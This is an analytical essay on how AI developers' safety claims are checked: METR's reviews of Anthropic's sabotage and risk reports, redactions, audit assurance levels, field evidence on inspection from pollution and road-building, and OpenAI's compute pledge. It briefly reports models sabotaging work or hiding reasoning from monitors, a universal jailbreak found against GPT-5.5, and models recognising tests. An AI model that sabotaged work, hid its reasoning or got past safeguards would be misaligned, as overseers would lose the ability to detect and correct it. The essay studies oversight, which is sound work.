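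Some redactions are easy to justify. The public version leaves out simple ways to disable Anthropic's internal monitoring, partly so that future models don't learn them from their training data. But a reader can't tell whether a redaction protects a safeguard or the company's reputation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, welcomes the Risk Reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

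Disclosure can also create legal risk. The contractor lapse continued for months after California's law took effect in January 2026. If Anthropic's statutory framework promises biological filters for contractors as well as customers, the Risk Report could be evidence that the company violated that framework. A competitor that never looked for such a gap, or found one and kept quiet, would have given the Attorney General no such evidence.

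## Outside reviewers with access to internal evidence

Readers of a developer's report on its own failures have to guess what it omits, but an outside reviewer can ask. Under a confidentiality agreement, the reviewer reads the text without redactions, asks for the evidence behind particular sentences and may question staff. METR, the nonprofit that keeps a list of safety frameworks, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports in this way since 2025. It publishes enough about its methods for readers to see which claims it checked and which it accepted without checking.

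### An answer that did not hold up

In summer 2025 Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models, meaning harmful actions they might take on their own that could contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the assessment as practice for duties the company might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and rates the risk as very low but not fully negligible.

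For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team. It also sent sample data from earlier tests of Claude Opus 4's behaviour, and the evidence it had used to decide that the model fell short of Anthropic's threshold for dangerous autonomy.

The reviewers then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of things that had to be true for their assessment to hold. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly weaken a dangerous capability, and that METR's access to the model was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen internally. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each item and explain why. The answers remain private, but METR asked the company to let employees read them so that anyone who knew an answer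 was wrong could object.

In one of its first answers, Anthropic indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it responds. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out suspicious reasoning, which makes monitoring less useful. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, but the error might have stayed in the report if METR had not asked.

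METR could not test the other answers as thoroughly. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, so their accounts would be independent of the official one. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. This is a weak check because few employees could know the truth about every item on a list that covers training, testing and monitoring.

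METR had to trust Anthropic on other claims. Part of Anthropic's argument used estimates of effective compute, the amount of computation a model would have needed to reach the same performance if algorithms had not improved. METR received details of the method but couldn't directly verify the figures. Anthropic also stated that no employee had reported a breach of its safety policy related to sabotage. METR would have had little chance of noticing if either claim had been false.

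### Redactions and revisions

METR judges redactions by asking what the company removed, whether its stated reasons are right, whether they outweigh the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing material affects any disagreement between reviewer and company. In 2025 it found Anthropic's redactions small and justified, but it asked for a public summary of one redacted subject, how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, because METR had agreed with Anthropic partly on that basis. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate, but kept the estimate private.

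METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, and five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled as protecting intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. On balance, METR accepted all five redactions. It did not assess whether the facts Anthropic had told it privately belonged in the report. A review of redactions misses any fact the company never put in the draft.

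In those private exchanges, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and some of the answers removed its objections. For example, METR asked why the new model refused fewer requests to help with AI safety research, and dropped the objection after Anthropic explained the cause. Readers know that the explanation satisfied METR but can't judge it themselves.

Other answers exposed problems. Anthropic told METR that its scan of training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. It also admitted that one of its experiments had methodological faults and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

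Anthropic revised both sabotage reports in response to METR's comments. In 2025, an early version of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. In 2026, revisions to the report led METR to remove six minor and two significant issues. These counts are hard to interpret because a company can settle an objection either by supplying evidence or by softening the disputed claim. In 2026, METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised report. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the review of the original, which shows how good the company's argument was before outside reviewers helped improve it.

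### Sixteen members of staff

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. The model had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Three initially said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with these five and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

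In March METR warned that the follow-up might have pressured the five, but repeated that all of them had changed their answers. Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations for *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May. One of the five turned out never to have directly answered the question. Anthropic explained that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had still counted the missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct the report.

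A more serious flaw was that the lowest probability on the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same unanimous result. The wording was also slanted towards reassuring answers, since the key table described the capabilities as ones "we don't expect to see". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample and an option for chances below 1%.

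METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. Given only the evidence in Anthropic's report, METR would probably have disagreed. A company deciding whether to release a model can't rely on public use to fill such a gap in its evidence, because that use comes after the release.

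### Who controls what the public reads

Between February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and to non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits after their comments.

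METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A company could leave at any point before approving its non-public facts, and METR would not reveal that it had taken part, so readers can't tell whether any companies besides the four that finished took part. METR also mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

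METR explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It is funded by donations and takes no fees for assessments, so it avoids the pressure auditors face when they are paid by the companies they assess. But METR still relies on the companies for access to models and free use of them, and a company that dislikes a review can withhold both next time.

In November 2026, METR published a deeper study of one question, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study drew on about 15 interviews and on internal data such as the benchmark scores of unreleased models, according to METR's account, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and could redact anything in the published version. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found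 most informative.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports his defence that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is also a safety reason. METR said the redactions mean the public must rely on its judgement more than it considers ideal.

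On the same day, METR published a separate review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report, having read the public and private versions of the report and other non-public data. According to ETV Bharat, METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", which nobody could have established without access to the private version. Readers can't tell how large the understatement was, because Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration.

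| METR's work | What the company could do before publication | What METR could do |
|---|---|---|
| Review of October 2025 | Check the text for confidential information | Keep its conclusions and tone |
| Reviews of March and May 2026 | Redact sensitive information, or veto the whole review | Say that it was carrying out a review, and say if redactions had occurred |
| Four-company pilot, early 2026 | Leave silently; redact or anonymise its own non-public facts | Publish the joint report without approval |
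| Study of November 2026 | Redact anything | Describe its access, and say whether its findings depended on redacted material |

A company could not have used the veto discreetly, even though it looks like the harshest of these terms. Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if none appeared. In the pilot, a company with embarrassing results could have avoided exposure more quietly.

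Voluntary access can also end too early. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, and within six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute could not verify the final version. The government therefore had evidence only about the earlier safeguards, and OpenAI's account was the only evidence about the released ones.

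### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more regular system. It defines frontier AI auditing as a process in which third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verify developers' safety and security claims and assess the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. That access can include model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff.

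How much an auditor needs to see depends on how much confidence the audit is meant to give. The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access and trust | What a clean audit could support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The auditor relies heavily on information from the company | Claims about a particular system, if the company's information is right | The best current practice; proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
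| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Claims about risk across the company, with some facts still taken on trust | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, across all relevant systems and processes | Company-wide claims with more confidence, but no guarantee against deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence that the auditor need not assume honesty | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

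METR's 2025 review belongs near the bottom of this scale because important parts of it depended on answers METR could not check. The November 2026 study was much deeper but covered only one subject. Both were far from AAL-4. To rule out a false figure for effective compute, for example, an auditor would need records of what the company's computers had done and good reason to believe nobody had edited them.

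Under the proposal, auditors would also examine the whole company instead of one model or one document. Such an auditor might have caught the lapse with Anthropic's contractors. METR started from the section of the report it was reviewing, whereas someone auditing safeguard coverage would start from a list of everywhere people could use Claude, which should include the contractors' platforms.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. They therefore recommend occasional deep audits of matters that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automated monitoring of anything that changes quickly.

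The long list of authors includes staff of METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, all of which could carry out such audits. That interest is a reason for caution about the case for more auditing, though it doesn't affect the definitions.

### When a review is compulsory

Under the current version of its policy, from July 2026, Anthropic must obtain a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version of the report is "significantly redacted".

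The first condition applies if Anthropic concludes either that a model could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has accelerated to roughly double its earlier rate and automated research is a likely cause. The second applies if an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully assess the risk from the public version of a report. That judgment falls to the chief executive, the officer responsible for the policy, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors.

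In its November study, METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration appeared to have been crossed already, according to thezvi. Her opinion does not trigger the duty, because the policy refers to what Anthropic concludes. McCandlish, who is also the officer responsible for the policy, said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood.

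So far, Anthropic has allowed more outside review than this clause requires. The Trust can also request a review at any time, but thezvi noted that it had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway.

Where the duty applies, the reviewer gets better terms than METR had in early 2026. Anthropic may withhold from the reviewer only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish anything, including complaints about Anthropic's conduct during the review. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people involved may have a financial interest in the company, and the Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

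Reviewers may not be able to meet the policy's timetable. Anthropic will ask them to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a report. METR took 69 days to publish its 2025 review after receiving the first draft, 29 days for its March 2026 review and 63 for the one in May. METR's *Updates* page dates its two reviews of the August report to October 20 and November 5, 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published it. Reviews this slow can improve the next report, but they come too late to help anyone decide whether to rely on the current one.

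Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, so a large developer will not be able to withdraw quietly from review when the evidence looks bad. The law will also cover companies that have never invited a detailed review, whereas METR's published reviews of risk reports all concern Anthropic. It is less clear that an Illinois auditor will probe a company's reasoning as METR did. Anthropic's own policy similarly separates external review of its Risk Reports from a check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The company commissions a third party to do this check roughly once a year, and it focuses on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

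### Auditing a standard that the developer wrote

An auditor checking only procedure would pass Anthropic, because it assessed the model's ability to automate research and published the result. METR checked whether the survey of 16 employees could support Anthropic's conclusion, and found that the answer sheet gave respondents no way to distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance.

Audits against a developer's own framework have the same weakness. For example, no auditor could find a breach of Google DeepMind's clause that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues found that every framework fell far short of their criteria, so a developer could pass an honest audit while promising little of what the researchers consider good practice. A pass would reward vague drafting, and could do harm if customers and legislators took it to mean that the company's models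 were safe.

Brundage and colleagues share part of this worry and warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". They propose that auditors choose their own criteria and measurements, and compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice as well as the company's own policies. They also want a nonprofit to supervise the auditors, modeled on the board that oversees company auditors in the United States. The nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from the government.

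On this view, audits help produce good standards, so auditing can start before those standards exist. Before METR read the survey, few people would have thought to require that a questionnaire about catastrophic risk include an option below 50%, but now the rule is obvious. Stelling and colleagues found few good provisions on risk analysis in existing frameworks, so a regulator writing a complete standard today would have little to copy.

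The argument convincingly explains how people learn what to require, but somebody also has to impose the requirement. METR could only recommend a better survey, and Anthropic was free to ignore the recommendation. If the audited company alone decides what goes into the next version of its framework, it may respond to an auditor's criticism by making a promise more exact or by deleting the promise. Standards and audits are more likely to improve together if a regulator or an independent standards body can turn one company's audit findings into a rule for all companies. New York's new office can write further rules, but the state doesn't require audits. Illinois requires audits but leaves developers to write the frameworks.

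Even without a new standard, auditors could start by stating what evidence would show a breach of each clause in a framework, and listing separately the clauses for which no such evidence could exist. A developer might still pass the audit, but its customers would know how many of its promises the auditor had been able to test.

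## Theory and field experiments on inspection

Once auditors know which promises they can test, they must still decide where to look, how often, and whether to announce the visit. Inspectors of factories, public works and air quality have faced these decisions for decades, and economists have measured what happened when inspection rules changed. None of these studies concerns AI, but the researchers could compare what the inspected party reported with an independent measurement. People checking AI developers usually lack such a measurement.

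### Why practice departs from the rules

Organisations often adopt formal policies because outsiders expect them to, as the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977). Managers gain legitimacy from the policy and leave daily work much as it was. Investors, customers and governments now expect AI developers to have safety frameworks, so a developer could publish one to meet that expectation without anyone in the company intending to deceive.

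Practice can also drift from a policy that everyone takes seriously. *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, describes teachers, police officers and welfare workers who had more cases than they had time to handle. They took shortcuts, and the shortcuts became the policy that the public experienced. An engineer who has to approve two hundred requests for access to model weights in a morning will probably stop reading them closely.

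Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky described a simpler obstacle in *Implementation* (1973), their account of a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California. They counted seventy separate agreements the programme needed. If each has a 99% chance of success, all seventy succeed only about half the time (0.99^70 ≈ 0.49). The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody gets a second try, so it underestimates the chances of organisations that notice a failed step and repeat it. A safety promise that passes from a developer to a hosting company and on to its suppliers has far fewer steps, but perhaps nobody watches all of them.

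These problems need different remedies. Inspection can expose a policy that exists only on paper. An overworked engineer needs fewer requests or more colleagues, and a threat of punishment might only make the engineer sign off faster. Penalties matter most when someone profits from breaking the commitment.

### When a breach pays

Suppose a developer gains g from an undetected breach but has a net loss of L if a regulator catches it. If the chance of detection is d, the developer's expected gain from the breach is (1 − d)g − dL. The developer does at least as well by complying when this is zero or less, which happens when d is at least g/(g + L).

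Suppose a developer could gain $50 million by releasing a model early without the promised tests. If getting caught would leave it $1 million worse off than complying, then complying is the better choice financially only when the chance of detection is above about 98%. That threshold falls to 20% if getting caught would leave it $200 million worse off. These figures are invented, and a real developer would have trouble estimating either the gain or the loss.

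L is the loss after the developer has given up its gain. If the developer keeps the $50 million and pays a $1 million fine, it is $49 million ahead even when detection is certain. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, so deterrence there depends on how many violations the state can prove and on what else the developer would lose, such as customers. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million, and a one-in-twelve chance of paying the full amount would cancel out a gain of €50 million.

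The chance of detection here has to include the chance of punishment. If inspectors visit half the sites and notice half the detectable faults there, and the regulator penalises half of what they report, the chance that a breach is penalised is only 12.5%. The condition also treats the company as one decision-maker. A manager who earns a bonus for an early release and leaves before the fine arrives can gain from a breach even if the company loses.

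### How many places to check

If a share p of sites has a fault and an inspector checks n sites at random, the chance of finding at least one faulty site is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When 2% of sites are faulty, 50 random checks find a fault 64% of the time. Raising that to 95% takes 149 checks. If the inspector overlooks half the faults, the chance with 50 checks falls to 39%.

With a 64% chance of detection, the developer in the example would comply if getting caught cost it about $29 million or more. An inspector can therefore deter some breaches without inspecting every site, as long as the developer can't predict which sites the inspector will choose.

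The formula works only for sites on the inspector's list, and no number of random checks will find a fault at a site the list omits. An inspector who sampled only from the places covered in Anthropic's February risk report would never have reached the contractors' platforms. Building the list from account records, invoices and network traffic is safer than relying on the company's own description of where people use its models.

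### Who picks and pays the inspector

Factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. But factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, while a proper one cost around $800 at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

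Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They picked about half the plants at random for a new system, assigned each of these an auditor at random, and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central pool. Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more.

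The remaining plants kept the old system, and late in the second year the researchers back-checked a sample of them too. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the researchers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut these false readings by about 80%.

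Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The improvement therefore came from changing the terms of the auditors' work, not from hiring more honest auditors.

Duflo and colleagues can't say which part of the package mattered most, because they tested it as a whole. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had its own effect, but they had no randomised comparison for that step. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. For example, an auditor who faces back-checks but relies on the plant for next year's contract still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

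Illinois's ban on audit fees that depend on the result removes the reward for a favourable report this year, but an auditor that hopes the developer will hire it again will still have an incentive to write one. The state could instead assign auditors and pay them from a fund that developers finance, which would need no new technology.

However, it would need enough competent auditors. In Gujarat, more auditors volunteered than the experiment could use, and they all measured the same pollutants in the same way. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and each would need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to get to know a client, which seems sensible for AI too.

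### Sending readings straight to the regulator

Chinese cities used to collect their own air-quality readings and submit them to the central government, which did not check them. Local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, so they had a reason to report clean air. The government then connected the monitoring stations to a national network that transmitted readings in real time.

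Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, compared readings just before and just after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres wide, immediately rose by 35%. Satellite measurements of haze did not change, and the stations kept using the same equipment and method for PM10. The most likely explanation is that officials had been leaving out or lowering high readings.

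Officials could have chosen a convenient date for the change, since this was not a randomised experiment. But the increase was larger than average in cities that automated on the central government's deadline. Greenstone and colleagues also looked at 74 cities individually and found signs of underreporting in 33. Sulphur dioxide readings showed no significant jump, but officials had much less to gain from altering them because PM10 determined a city's official pollution index more than 90% of the time.

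Automation made it harder to change a reading after the instrument had taken it, but officials could still interfere with the instrument. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) describes officials who sprayed water near sensors and, in Xi'an, stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it selected and paid itself.

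Cities responded by giving more business to the firms that ran their monitors. The chance that a city had awarded its assigned firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After a city awarded such a contract, its stations reported less pollution while satellite readings stayed the same, and environmental agencies took fewer enforcement actions against companies near the stations for air pollution. Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that in cities that awarded these contracts, collusion undid between 65% and 130% of any improvement from the reform.

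This evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment because the cities chose when to sign the contracts. But contracts increased only in cities whose leaders were young enough for another promotion, as one would expect if leaders wanted better readings to advance their careers.

An AI developer could send an outside body a continuous record of whether each safeguard is running on each platform. Staff could then no longer tidy up the figures before a yearly report. But they could still leave a filter on and set it to block almost nothing, so the outside body would also have to test whether the filter works.

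The Chinese contracts are also a warning about auditors' other business, since a company that audits a developer may also want to sell it testing or advice. Banning such sales would make the auditor more independent but might leave fewer firms willing to do audits. Fisman and colleagues suggest this potential shortage as a possible reason the Chinese government never imposed such a ban.

Operators can also avoid a bad reading by taking no reading at all. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (2021), Mu, Rubin and Zou examined an air monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, after suspicions that somebody had deliberately shut it down during a traffic jam in 2013. They found that its sampling rate was 33% lower on days with a pollution alert. Zou described the US Acid Rain Program's solution to this problem on the podcast Resources Radio. If too much data is missing, the programme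 fills the gap with the highest recent value, so a power plant gains nothing by switching its monitor off. An AI regulator could likewise treat every hour without a log as an hour in which the safeguard was off.

### Inspections that people can see coming

American air monitors provide a good test of what happens when everyone knows the inspection dates. The US Environmental Protection Agency let many sites measure particles only one day in six, on a schedule it published in advance. This cost about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily monitoring.

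Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013. The air contained 1.6% more particles on unmonitored days. Sites with daily monitoring showed no such gap, and the gap disappeared where a site closed. Zou did not run an experiment, but the monitoring schedule is a convincing explanation because few other things follow a six-day cycle.

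The 1.6% gap is an average that includes many places with no reason to cheat. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard, and disappeared when pollution was far below it. An auditor who finds a small average difference between inspected and uninspected days at an AI company should therefore look separately at the weeks before a major release, when skipping a safeguard saves the most time.

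Local governments, as well as factories, contributed to the gap. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask people to drive less and save energy, which can lower the reading. Local officials had a motive to do this because the federal government penalises a whole county when its air fails the standard. Similarly, a company's safety team might help the company prepare for an audit, even though the team's job is to find the problems the audit should reveal.

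More frequent monitoring seems to help. Around sites that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Random monitoring dates would be another solution, but they were impractical for equipment whose filters staff had to collect and take to a laboratory.

Checking random days is easier with AI developers, because computers can log every access request and every blocked message. An auditor can pick the days after they have passed, when it is too late for staff to change how they behaved. The logs must be complete, and any edits by staff must leave a trace. Checking logs can't replace live tests of a model, and in those tests the model may recognise that it is being tested.

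### When inspection is certain but punishment is not

Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) tested the effect of guaranteed audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. In randomly chosen villages, officials learned before construction began that the government's audit agency would examine their project. This raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to 100%.

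To find out how much money went missing, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Other researchers surveyed local prices and wages. Olken then compared each road's estimated cost with what the village said it had spent. Some material always gets lost in construction, so the team also built four short test roads to measure how much is lost when nobody is stealing.

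In villages without the promised audit, 27.7% of the reported spending on roads was missing, compared with 19.2% in the audited villages, a reduction of almost a third. If audits made no difference, a gap this large would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. For roads and smaller works such as culverts together, that probability is about 3%.

Most of the effect seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers measured the roads before the final audits, and villages that had already received an early audit did no better than those still waiting for one. The audits worked even though people often considered the audit agency itself corrupt, according to J-PAL's *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by a network of poverty researchers.

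Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared in villages where an audit was certain. The auditors found something wrong in 90% of villages, but most of it was poor paperwork, such as a missing receipt or a badly kept ledger, which does not prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare, and the main threat was that auditors would read their findings aloud to voters at a village meeting. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6% in villages where the head faced re-election within two years. That estimate comes from fewer villages, so it is less certain than the main result.

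In the Gujarat experiment, too, better information changed behaviour mainly where a serious penalty was likely. Pollution at the plants with the new audit system fell by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. A few extremely dirty plants account for part of that average fall, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times over the limit.

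AI audits could easily produce findings like the Indonesian ones. An auditor may establish that a form is missing or an approval came late but be unable to show that anyone took a dangerous shortcut. If the penalty for bad paperwork is small, a developer will mostly just improve its paperwork. Legislators who want more than that have to set the penalty for an unexplained gap in the records in advance.

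People may also shift to misconduct that the auditors don't check. Olken's auditors did not look at who worked on the roads, and project officials in the audited villages gave more jobs to their relatives. Olken notes that the officials may have had an innocent reason, because facing an audit could have led them to hire people they trusted to work well. For AI, an auditor who always examines the consumer app should sometimes examine internal tools instead.

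Audits might also weaken other kinds of scrutiny. In some villages, Olken sent out hundreds of invitations to the meetings on project spending, which raised attendance by about 40% but had little average effect on missing money. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* and found that greater participation by villagers had a large effect, but only where no audit was coming. Perhaps the other villagers left the job to the auditors. A state that introduces AI audits shouldn't assume that journalists, customers and researchers will keep checking as carefully.

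### Where AI differs from factories and roads

Researchers could compare hundreds of factories and villages, but there are only a handful of large AI developers. A regulator can't randomly assign half of them to a new audit system and expect a clear result. The Gujarat experiment ranked auditors by accuracy, which a regulator would also struggle to do if each auditor had one client. But a single developer may have thousands of access requests, test runs and user accounts, so an auditor can still draw a large random sample of these.

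The Gujarat auditors measured quantities that had legal limits. If an auditor reported 140 milligrams of particles per cubic metre and a back-check days later found 300, there was good reason to suspect the auditor, at least if it happened repeatedly. But two honest experts can read the same evidence about an AI model and disagree on whether its risk is "acceptable". Back-checks are therefore much better suited to indicators, such as whether a second person approved each request, than to overall judgements of safety. Proposals for regular AI audits could include back-checks of such indicators without waiting for experts to agree on the overall judgements.

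Each study also relied on a measurement that the inspected party didn't control, such as a satellite reading or a hole in a road. Customers can provide similar measurements for a public chatbot, but not for access to model weights, because the developer controls the machines that keep the records.

The most important difference is the kind of harm. Pollution does its damage gradually, so a reform that removes a third of it is a clear success. But some AI commitments are meant to prevent an irreversible event, such as the theft of a dangerous model's weights. Suppose a company has 100 security lapses a year, each with an independent 1% chance of leading to a theft. The chance of at least one theft that year is 63%. If inspection cuts the lapses by 30%, about as much as the Indonesian audits cut missing money, the chance is still 51%. To bring it below 10%, the company would have to cut lapses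 to ten or fewer a year, or add other defences that make each lapse less likely to lead to a theft.

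## Insiders, leaks and documents obtained by law

The number of security lapses at a company depends partly on how much money, staff and computing power it devotes to preventing them. Customers can't measure those resources, but employees often know about them. Employees may also know who objected to a release, who overruled the objection and which managers approved an internal rule. The public learns these things when an insider talks, or when a court or regulator forces the company to hand over its records.

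### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to study how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In the announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means computing power, mostly time on specialised chips.

Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with six people familiar with the team's work. They said its total computing power never came close to 20%. According to them, the team drew on OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives repeatedly refused its requests for more chips between budget meetings. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's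 co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Five senators asked OpenAI in a letter (US Senate, 2024) whether it planned to honour the pledge. The company replied that it would continue to do so over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). It added that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not one team.

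The original wording partly supports OpenAI. The announcement calls the team the company's "chief basic research bet" but adds that "we expect many teams to contribute", so it is wrong to describe the pledge as 20% for one team. However, OpenAI had reserved the computing power for controlling superintelligence, and had described making current products such as ChatGPT safe as separate work. By telling the senators that the pledge covered safety work in general, OpenAI gave itself many more ways to meet the pledge.

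The pledge is also vague about timing. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. On the last reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver. The pledge is also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount becomes a smaller part of the company's total as that total grows. If the total grew tenfold by 2027, 5% of the 2023 amount would be 0.5% of the new total.

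Kahn's reporting is strong evidence that the team was short of computing power, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. Six people close to a team of about 25 had probably discussed the problem with one another, so their accounts are not independent. But they disagreed about when the shortage began, which makes a rehearsed story less likely. Records of the computing power each project used could show whether OpenAI kept the pledge, if OpenAI also said which projects counted toward it.

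Insiders have also described how little time some tests got. The Washington Post reported in July 2024, in an article carried by the Sun Journal, that testers had compressed the safety evaluations of OpenAI's GPT-4o into a single week despite complaints from employees. The evaluations were the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. Staff expected the model to pass, so they were objecting to the haste and not to a known danger. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

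### Microsoft's test in India

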